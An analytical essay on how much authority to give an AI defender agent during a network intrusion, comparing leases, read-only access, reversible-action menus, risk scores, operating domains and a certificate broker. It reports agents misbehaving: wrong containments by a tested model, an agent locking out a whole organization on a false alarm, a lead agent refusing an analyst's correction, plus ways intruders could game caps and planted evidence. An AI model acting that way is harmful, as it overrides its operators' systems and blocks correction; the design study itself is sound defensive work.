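The engineer had good reason to leave this power out of the 02:00 grant, but without it the company may be unable to end the intrusion. *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, puts mass replacement of credentials first among the measures that worked.

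### When the model refuses

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack log with leading commercial models that run on their providers' servers. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and harmful code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face says the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. ZenML identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

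The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The model worked out how the intruders had scrambled their data and helped build a tool for browsing the log. Neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company, which Hugging Face describes as a second benefit.

This was a limit on the use of a model. Hugging Face had the logs and its software could read every line, so no access right was missing. Making the agents administrators of every cluster would not have helped, because the refusal came from providers who had no part in the company's permissions. A defender AI that runs on such a model could have a grant covering everything it needed on pay-7 and still stop work at 02:07, when it opened the first log file that contained an exploit.

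The episode shows a weakness of limits fixed in advance. The providers set their rules before the incident, for all customers at once, based on what a request looks like, but attackers and defenders send much the same text. An emergency template can fail in the same way, because its author also has to set limits without seeing the case. The company can correct its own template at 02:10 if someone with authority is awake, but it can only ask a provider to change a safeguard.

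Removing the safeguards would be a poor response. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. It advises companies to have a suitable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. Cloud Security Alliance quotes Gadi Evron, chief executive of Knostic, who recommends arranging access to both commercial and open-weight models with security skills. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns more generally against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material.

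### The Exchange web shells

A defensive grant can also be narrow and work as written. In early 2021, several hacking groups used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, which runs an organization's email, to break into thousands of servers. They left behind web shells, small programs that let an outsider control a server remotely. Microsoft announced the flaws on 2 March and released tools and patches, and many owners cleaned their servers, but hundreds of web shells remained in the United States at the end of March.

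On 13 April the US Justice Department (2021) announced that a court had authorized the FBI to copy and remove the web shells that one early group had left. The FBI sent each server a command through the web shell itself, which told the server to delete the file at one exact location. The FBI (2021) published an anonymized example:

```
del /f "C:\inetpub\wwwroot\aspnet_client\system_web\CEzmlYXD.aspx"
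```

The task suited a fixed scope. The files stayed where they were, all in the same folder and with eight-character names. The FBI had already identified the affected servers, and deleting one small file was unlikely to interrupt anybody's email. Each deletion also ended the FBI's access, because it closed the route by which the command had arrived.

The FBI could have done much more to each server than the court allowed, because a web shell built for remote control accepts other commands too. The bureau kept to the authorization because it answers to a court, whereas an AI agent needs a reference monitor to enforce its limits.

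The narrow scope also meant that the FBI did not patch the flaws or look for other malicious software. Another intruder could have entered through the same flaws the next day. According to the FBI's notice, an intruder on an Exchange server could already have stolen users' credentials, added accounts and moved to other systems, and deleting a web shell reverses none of that. The Justice Department warned in the heading of its announcement that owners might need to take further steps to patch the software and expel hackers from their networks.

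Stopping there was reasonable for an outside agency acting on other people's computers, because the owners had the right to finish the job and the FBI was trying to notify them. The same scope would suit a company less well on its own network if nobody was ready to take over. In the pay-7 incident, the equivalent would be to delete the harmful program from pay-7 but leave build-2 able to install it again.

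### Ten grants in a row

The engineer could keep every grant small and issue a new one at each step. This works only if most of the grants are sufficient, and small errors add up over a long incident. Noyan's trained classifier withheld a needed permission on 21 percent of office tasks. If a defender's grants fell short at the same rate, and each error were independent of the others, the chance that ten grants in a row would all suffice would be:

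(1 − 0.21)¹⁰ = 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.09

The chance that ten grants in a row are all sufficient is about 9 percent. For the four steps in the pay-7 table, the chance is 39 percent. On average, the first insufficient grant would come at about the fifth step. A classifier that met Noyan's standard by under-granting on just under 10 percent of tasks would still get through ten grants without an error only about 35 percent of the time. Raising that to 90 percent would require an error rate of about 1 percent per grant.

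These figures are only an illustration, because the 21 percent comes from office work. The rate during an intrusion could be well above that, because grants are written from worse descriptions and have to name particular machines. It could also be lower, because a defender works with a smaller set of actions.

Independence is the less plausible assumption. One missing fact, such as the intruder's control of an administrator's account, can make several grants too small at once, and some incidents are harder than others. Suppose each grant has a 2 percent chance of falling short in half of all incidents and a 40 percent chance in the other half, for an average of 21 percent. Ten grants would then all suffice in 82 percent of the easy incidents and fewer than 1 percent of the hard ones, or 41 percent overall. Treating the grants as independent, each with a 21 percent chance of falling short,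 gives about 9 percent, which is too low overall and far too high for the hard incidents.

An insufficient grant also doesn't mean a failed defense, since the agent can ask for the missing right. At 21 percent, about two of the ten grants would need correcting. If the engineer took five minutes over each, the incident would last about ten minutes longer. That delay would matter little if the intruder were slowly copying files from one isolated host, but it could decide the outcome if the intruder were a step away from the signing key.

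### Routine incidents

The case for fixed scopes is stronger than the Hugging Face intrusion suggests, because most incidents are probably very different. In that intrusion, many agents with their safeguards off attacked in parallel for four and a half days, over a weekend. Companies more often face a stolen password, an infected laptop or one server with a known flaw. To contain one of these, a defender isolates a host, stops a program, revokes a key, suspends an account or blocks an address. Each action has one identifiable target, and a company can prepare a template for each.

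The Exchange case offers some support. Owners removed web shells from thousands of servers on their own, and only hundreds remained for the FBI. Many people could therefore carry out a short, well-described repair, but the Justice Department's figures don't include how many of those owners had an intruder elsewhere in their networks, so they can't be used to judge whether the repair was enough.

The first steps at Hugging Face were also short. The team shut down one component and cut off one route into the network. According to Willison, Hugging Face had already revoked the stolen credentials OpenAI had found when OpenAI contacted it about them on 20 July. An agent could have carried out those first steps under a narrow grant. The company needed broad authority afterwards, when it had to make sure no intruder was left inside.

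Ordinary least privilege also affects how large an incident becomes. According to noze, three common mistakes made the intrusion serious: the connector with unlimited rights, a signing key stored where a compromised program could read it, and a valid network key left on a machine that ran outsiders' code. SANS likewise attributes the intrusion mostly to exposed service credentials. Without these mistakes, the intrusion might have stayed on a few workers, and a template for compromised workers might have been enough. That is plausible but uncertain, because the agents tried thousands of routes and might have found another.

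A routine incident and an open-ended one can look alike at the start. The 02:00 alert about pay-7 would be the same whether the intruder had stolen one service key or had controlled the identity system since Monday. Hugging Face's system connected the signs of the intrusion but rated them too low to wake anyone. So the engineer has to choose the first grant before she knows which kind of incident it is.

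## Widening a defender's authority in steps

The engineer can widen the agent's authority as evidence comes in, rather than choosing between the 02:00 grant and an administrator role. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. The extended incident is a good test of them because its trail ran from one host to the identity system. To compare delays, we assume the engineer takes five minutes over each decision.

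### A request for each new resource

The agent could keep its small grant and ask again whenever the trail leads to something new. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a lease that names the agent, the task, the objects, the permitted operations and an expiry time. The lease becomes invalid if the task, object or risk level changes, so the agent would have to ask again when it moves from pay-7 to build-2. If a person takes over, the agent loses its right to make changes.

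*AgentBetta* (2026) also limits what an agent can ask for. Its controller may predict that an extra permission would help, but it can add only permissions from a set that someone else defined in advance. The tests provide little evidence of how much safety this adds, because every agent in the comparison ran behind the same enforcement layer, which blocked forbidden actions.

If the engineer approves each of the four rows in the earlier table as a batch, the agent makes four requests and waits 20 minutes in total. An intruder working at the pace of the Hugging Face attack would take more than 100 actions in that time. If every token covers one action on one resource, the agent needs about 68 tokens before it isolates any of the 60 hosts. The engineer is unlikely to read 68 requests carefully at two in the morning, so she would approve them in batches anyway.

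Her decisions also depend on the agent's account of the evidence, and the intruder may have planted some of that evidence. An approval caveat on a token would prove that she agreed, but not that her decision was correct.

### Wide reading, narrow writing

Most of the waiting is for permission to read. The agent needs build-2's records to learn about the 60 hosts, and the sign-in records to learn about the administrator's account. If it can read all of these from the start, it can investigate without stopping, then ask once for all the changes it wants to make. The engineer gets one request and sees the full chain of evidence before she decides.

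Jarmak cites a summary of a year of internal agent deployments that supports this split. In those deployments, overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. Jarmak recommends read-only access by default, enforced through the permissions themselves.

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives an example of such a role for network operations. Its holder can view devices, workflows and the network layout, but can query the layout only for data centers whose names start with dc1, dc2 or dc3. A company could write a similar role for its defender AI, covering logs and configuration records but not customer data or the file that holds the signing key.

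Wide read access reduces secrecy, because the agent would also read any credentials in the logs. It is much safer if the agent can message only a few internal recipients and can't use credentials it finds.

### A menu of reversible actions

The company can also decide in advance which actions the agent may take on its own, and allow only those that someone can undo. With such permission, the agent could have paused build-2's installations at 02:07, isolated the hosts that were sending data at 02:13 and suspended both accounts at 02:20 without waiting.

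A defender limited to reversible actions could not have replaced the signing key at 02:27, because replacing it invalidates the old tokens, and only restoring the compromised key would make them valid again. Reversible actions can contain an intruder, but removing one usually requires an irreversible action.

Reversible mistakes can also add up to an outage. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four models as incident responders in simulated attacks with misleading evidence, and the instructions listed every containment tool. GPT-5.2 took containment action in all 40 of its episodes, and at least one action was wrong in 82.5 percent of them. It had fetched trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5 percent of its containment actions. Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, so their weakness was a lack of restraint. OpenAI has since released several newer models, which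 may do better.

Requiring the agent to cite evidence the intruder can't write, as suggested for pay-7, would supply part of the restraint GPT-5.2 lacked. The menu should also exclude the identity system and the engineer's console, since isolating either could leave nobody able to reverse the other actions.

### Sub-agents under a coordinator

A company can divide the work among several agents. One reads logs, one isolates hosts and one suspends accounts, while a coordinator decides what to do next but holds none of their rights. An intruder who hijacks the log reader then gains no power to change anything.

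This is difficult under the usual delegation rule, which lets an agent pass on only what it holds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines an agent's effective rights as those that appear at every step of its delegation chain. Under that definition, sub-agents below a coordinator with no rights would have none either, so their grants have to come from elsewhere.

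*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) provides a way to do this for coding agents. Before work starts, a model predicts which permissions the whole task and the coordinator will each need. The host program checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling on the task's permissions and a separate, possibly smaller set for the coordinator. Sub-agents draw their permissions from the ceiling, so they can hold some that the coordinator lacks. However, the delegating agent also proposes how much authority the sub-agent should get, so a hijacked coordinator could request as much as the ceiling allows. In the extended incident, no prediction made at 02:00 would have included the identity system.

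Splitting the rights can also stop one agent from correcting another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which the lead agent isolated the gateway vpn-gw-1. An analyst agent had a record showing that the intrusion was on vpn-gw-2 and told the lead. The lead replied that it could not authorize a change of target and asked the analyst to note the conflict in its own record. The wrong containment remained in the final records. At pay-7, an analyst agent that disagrees with the coordinator should be able to alert the engineer directly.

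### Levels and caps

The amount of supervision can also depend on the action. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, define six levels for agents that change a company's infrastructure. At the lowest, the agent only advises. An agent can restart a simple service after an automated policy check, but a firewall change needs approval from automated reviewers and from people. Deleting audit logs is prohibited at any time. The level depends on a score:

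```
score = α·B + β·P + γ·D + δ·I + η·U
```

B measures how many systems the action affects, P how much extra privilege it needs, D how sensitive the data is, I how hard the action is to undo, and U how uncertain the evidence is. Security engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with expert judgments. Isolating pay-7 would score fairly low, and replacing the signing key would score high on almost every term. U raises the score when evidence is missing, so the agent would have the least freedom early in an intrusion, when a quick isolation could do the most good.

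*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses simpler rules, written for business software. An action's risk rises one level if it affects more than 10 entities, another if it handles more than 5 items in a batch, and another if nobody can undo it. It falls one level if the action affects exactly one entity. The risk of isolating all 60 hosts would rise two levels, and the risk of isolating pay-7 would fall one.

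An agent could avoid both increases by isolating the 60 hosts in twelve batches of five, so the cap has to count every host that any agent isolates during the incident. If the cap is five and three of the 60 hosts are sending data, the agent can isolate all three immediately. If 20 are sending data, 15 keep sending until the engineer answers. An intruder who knows about the cap could use it up by making five harmless hosts look infected.

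### The designs compared

The delays below come from the five-minute assumption, so the differences between them matter more than the figures.

| Design | Time spent waiting for approval | Rights held at the peak | Worst mistake still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 02:00 grant alone | None, because the agent can't go beyond pay-7 | Three rights over one host and one key | Leaving the intruder in control of build-2 and the identity system |
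| A request for each new resource | About 20 minutes | Every approved grant that has not expired | The engineer approves a harmful action based on planted evidence |
| Wide reading, narrow writing | About 5 minutes | Reading nearly all logs, changing only pay-7 and its key | Secrets from the whole company leak |
| Menu of reversible actions | None for containment, 5 minutes for the signing key | Isolating any host and suspending any account on the menu | Isolating most of the company at once |
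| Sub-agents under a coordinator | Up to 20 minutes, less if the engineer approves grants together | One kind of right for each agent, but all of them between the agents | The coordinator directs every agent at the wrong target |
| Levels with a cap of five hosts | None below the cap, 5 minutes above it | Isolating five hosts, plus whatever the engineer approves | Five wrong isolations, with no allowance left for the right ones |
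| Administrator role | None | Everything | A hidden second administrator account, or erased machines and logs |

For the extended incident, the best combination of these designs is probably wide access to logs, a menu of reversible actions with a cap, and human approval for any change to the identity system. The agent could then investigate and contain most of the intrusion without waiting, and the engineer would need to make only a few decisions.

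### An operating domain for cyber defense

Regulators of self-driving cars use the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as certain roads or weather. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, apply the idea to AI agents that defend networks. Their version has four dimensions, and an action is inside the domain only if the company has authorized that combination of all four. Their example looks roughly like this:

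```
assets:     non-production machines, sandboxed accounts
time:       supervised normal operation, approved low-change periods
data:       public, internal, low sensitivity
responses:  observe, alert, throttle, isolate one host
```

The domain excludes production administrator roles, customer-facing services and sensitive personal data, as well as periods of maintenance or software deployment. Two people must approve isolating a customer-facing service or revoking a production role. The agent may never revoke credentials for the whole organization on its own.

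An exception rule can widen the domain temporarily. For example, if there is a severe ransomware warning and a recent integrity check, the agent may isolate production machines that the domain would otherwise exclude. Under the sample domain, the defender AI could not have isolated pay-7 by itself, because customers depend on it. To allow that, the company would have had to write a similar exception for data theft before the incident.

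The agent also works in one of four states: only advising, taking reversible actions, taking high-impact actions that a person reviews afterward, or halted with minimal authority. For each state, Kang and colleagues define the probability that a qualified person could override the agent within a set time. A company estimates this from its records of how quickly staff respond and whether the override channels work. The estimate is useful because it tests the claim that a human is supervising. If the on-call engineer responds within the limit in only half of the drills, the company can't rely on her to catch a mistake.

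They combine these parts into a measure of how much responsibility an action places on the company that deployed the agent:

```
L = α·[action outside the domain] + β·(1 − P) + γ·[safeguards violated]
```

P is the override probability, and each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if not. The company's policy sets the weights. The result guides a review after the incident and is not a calculation of damages.

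#### Clock drift that looks like an attack

Kang and colleagues illustrate the framework with two scenarios they invented. The pass and fail marks they assign show how an audit would work, not how any deployed system performed.

In one scenario, a company uses an agent to protect its accounts and has mistakenly allowed it to revoke credentials for the whole organization. Staff sign in with a password and a six-digit code that an app calculates from a shared secret and the current time.

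1. Maintenance work causes the server's clock to drift.
2. The server rejects correct codes, because it calculates them for a different time.
3. The agent sees a burst of failed sign-ins and concludes that someone is trying stolen passwords on a large scale.
4. It revokes everyone's credentials, which locks out the whole organization.
5. A person hears about it only after the revocation.

The agent had no signal that maintenance was under way, nobody had tested it on clock drift, and nothing limited how many accounts one action could affect. Kang and colleagues recommend these changes:

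- The agent loses the power to revoke credentials for the whole organization on its own.
- The head of the security team and the owner of the identity system must both approve any high-impact change to accounts.
- If a clock problem or a maintenance flag is active, the agent can only advise or has to halt.
- The company uses smaller measures instead, such as limiting the rate of sign-in attempts, asking for extra proof of identity, or blocking the sources of the failed attempts.

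These remedies fit the scenario well, but two of them would cause trouble at pay-7. At 02:27, the company needs to replace the signing key and end every session, which is close to what the agent did by mistake. The rule permits this with two approvals, but the second approver may be asleep, so the company would need a second person on call. The maintenance rule also lets the intruder reduce the defender AI to giving advice if he can set the flag or disturb a clock. The company should take those signals from a system that the monitored machines can't change, and wake the engineer whenever one of them restricts the agent.

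### Emergencies inside and outside the checks

He and Yu have published two compatible designs that handle emergencies differently. In both, an agent has no credentials to change anything in production. It proposes a specific change, and the Sovereign Assurance Boundary checks the change against policy and evidence and signs a certificate. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a second component that verifies the certificate, checks that conditions have not changed, obtains a short-lived credential and makes the change itself.

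They give a proof sketch for the broker. Suppose an agent has caused a change without a valid matching certificate. Either it went directly to the cloud platform, which accepts changes only from the broker, or it went through the broker, which would have refused. Both cases contradict the assumption. The proof does not establish whether a change was wise, and it holds only if the platform rejects changes from everyone else, the company's signing keys are safe, and the agent cannot use emergency accounts.

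That last assumption places break-glass access outside the proof. If the broker can't reach the service that records revocations, it refuses all changes after five seconds, so a stolen certificate can't outlive its revocation. A company must still be able to repair its systems during such an outage, so He and Yu let an authorized person sign an override under a separate policy, which triggers an alert and leaves a permanent record. The proof is about what agents can do, and it still holds because they have no access to the override.

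In the Sovereign Assurance Boundary, He and Yu argue that overrides that bypass the checks remove the evidence needed to hold anyone accountable. They want emergency actions to pass through the same checks under tighter limits, with narrow scopes, short-lived certificates and a mandatory follow-up review that replays each decision. Otherwise an attacker, or an impatient administrator, has a reason to declare an emergency.

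The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they address different failures. If the checks work but someone is in a hurry, the stricter emergency route is better. It adds little delay of its own, since the broker took about 28 milliseconds for changes on Kubernetes and 137 on AWS. If the checking service has failed, tighter certificates are useless because nobody can issue or verify them. A company needs both routes, and only people should be able to use the break-glass one. In He and Yu's description, the broker verifies the signed override, so the break-glass route still works if the revocation service fails, but not if the broker does.

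Neither design suits a defender AI without changes. When a monitor detects a live intrusion, the Sovereign Assurance Boundary cancels pending certificates, suspends the affected area and sends new proposals to people. That is sensible if the agent may be part of the problem, but a defender AI would lose its authority when the alert arrived. The company would need to keep a separate, pretested set of containment actions available during a suspension.

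The broker's check for changed conditions could also block a defender. In a simulation with the strictest setting, it refused 4.2 percent of requests because the target had changed, and edits to descriptions and tags counted as changes. An intruder who can edit pay-7's tags could therefore keep invalidating the certificates that authorize isolating it. The broker's short-lived credentials last 60 seconds on Kubernetes but 15 minutes on AWS, which is the minimum AWS allows and half the length of the pay-7 grant.

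### When narrow grants add up

The main objection to widening authority in steps is that the grants can add up to something close to the administrator role. By 02:35, the agent would have received rights to read the logs of more than 60 hosts, isolate many of them, suspend accounts, replace the signing key and remove roles. These are most of the rights that made the administrator role look dangerous, and each grant would have seemed reasonable when the engineer approved it.

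Grants can also be more dangerous together than separately. He and Yu give the example of an agent that opens a firewall, expands a role, restores an old version of a service and exports logs. Each step might pass review, but together they could expose private data. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden right together even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest example needs only three rights. Suppose one agent can read an encrypted administrator password in build-2's records, and another can read the key that decrypts it. Neither can sign in as the administrator alone, but together they can. A review that checks only what each single right leads to will miss this, because neither right alone leads to administrator access. The proof shows that checking each grant by itself can't establish that the set is safe, not that every combination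 is dangerous.

Parisel (2026) points out in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access to it, which a list of direct permissions would not show. Parisel therefore measures what an agent could bring about together with every agent it can influence.

#### What expiry recovers

Expiry limits how much authority the agent holds at once, even if the total granted over the night is large. Suppose each new grant lasts ten minutes. By the time the agent receives the rights over the signing key at 02:27, its grants for build-2 and the 60 hosts have expired, at 02:17 and 02:23 respectively, so a hijacked agent could no longer act on either. Tallam requires a finite expiry on every right and has a controller renew rights for long tasks, so each extension leaves a record.

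Stepwise grants also limit the damage earlier in the night. Noyan points out that nobody can misuse a credential the system never issued, however clever the agent is. At 02:13, an intruder who had taken over the agent would have no rights over the identity system, whereas an administrator role would have given him those rights at 02:00.

But expiry doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and it helps least with the power to assign roles, because a new administrator account outlasts the grant that created it. If each of the 68 narrow grants carries a small chance of error, the risk builds up even if none of them overlap. In a test on one workstation, He and Yu's prototype wrongly admitted 0.4 percent of proposals. At that rate, if errors were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe admission in 68 would be about 24 percent.

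#### What separation recovers

If different agents hold the rights to read logs, isolate hosts and change accounts, a hijacker has to control more than one of them to do the worst damage. *AuthorityLens* (2026) measures this by finding the smallest groups of agents and people that could together bring about an outcome. It found that a restriction helps only if it closes every route to an outcome. The planning mode in OpenCode, a coding tool, blocks the ordinary editing function but still lets the agent run commands and delegate work, and it changed neither of the study's measures. A planning mode in Gemini removed the command line itself, and the number of outcomes the system could produce fell from 552 to 76. Adding a reviewer closed no route but required one more participant to agree.

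The agents also need to fail independently. *Bounded Agents* (2026) analyzes delegation mainly on the assumption that an attacker controls only one participant. At pay-7, the log reader, the host agent and the account agent might all run on the same model and read the same planted lines, so one deception could mislead all three. Parisel treats any two agents that can exchange messages as able to influence each other, since a reply can carry instructions back to the agent that sent the task. The coordinator talks to every sub-agent, so under this rule it links the rights that the design separated.

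#### What limits on combinations recover

A monitor that records an agent's actions can block a later action that would be harmless alone. In Tallam's example, an agent loses the right to send messages outside the company after reading confidential material. For the incident, the company could bar an agent that has read the identity system's records from posting to the status page, or bar any agent from both replacing a signing key and assigning roles.

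This addresses the objection most directly, but the rules cover only the combinations that someone thought to list. They also obstruct legitimate work, as Noyan's rules against dangerous pairs did. The monitor has to share its memory across every agent in the incident, or two agents could each perform half of a forbidden pair. Tallam argues for the architecture's guarantees but does not prove them formally. Tallam has tested the architecture's decision-making core, but not the whole system with live agents.

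A fixed ceiling, like Noyan's department limits, is a cruder control. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes giving an agent that belongs to no department its own ceiling. A low ceiling would stop a defender AI from accumulating authority but could also prevent it from containing the intruder. The ceiling could reasonably leave assigning roles, deleting logs and altering backups to people, since the agent needs none of these powers to contain an intruder.

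### The service that issues the grants

Some component must be able to issue every grant, so it has a broad role even if no agent does. In He and Yu's system, that component is the broker, the only part that can take on powerful administrator roles. They acknowledge that an intruder who gained control of the broker, or of the keys that sign certificates, could defeat every other protection.

Moving the role to the broker is still better than giving it to the agent. The broker's prototype has about 4,200 lines of code and follows fixed rules, so an analyst can study what it will do, and a planted log line can't make it ignore a signature. But the broker doesn't check whether a certified change makes sense. If a planted line convinces the agent, the automated reviewers and the engineer that build-2 must stop, the broker will stop build-2.

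The extended incident exposes a more serious weakness. By 02:27, the intruder may have the identity system's signing key. If the engineer signs in through that system to approve grants, an intruder with the key could sign in as her and approve any grant, and the issuing service would treat it as genuine. He and Yu's proof assumes that the platform's identity controls are sound, so it no longer applies.

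Jarmak recommends keeping recovery separate from whatever might fail, and extends this to services that can issue credentials. The issuing service should therefore not depend on the identity system it may have to help repair. The engineer could approve grants with a hardware key, which the issuing service would check directly against a list of approvers kept outside the identity system.

The company can also divide the power to issue rights, for example between one service for hosts and another for accounts, with different keys and different people in charge. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar limit on which rights a delegator may hand out, which they call meta-permissions. An intruder who took over the host service could then disconnect every machine but could not create an administrator. During an incident, the engineer would have to deal with both services, and if one failed, break-glass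 access would be her only quick way to grant the rights it controls.
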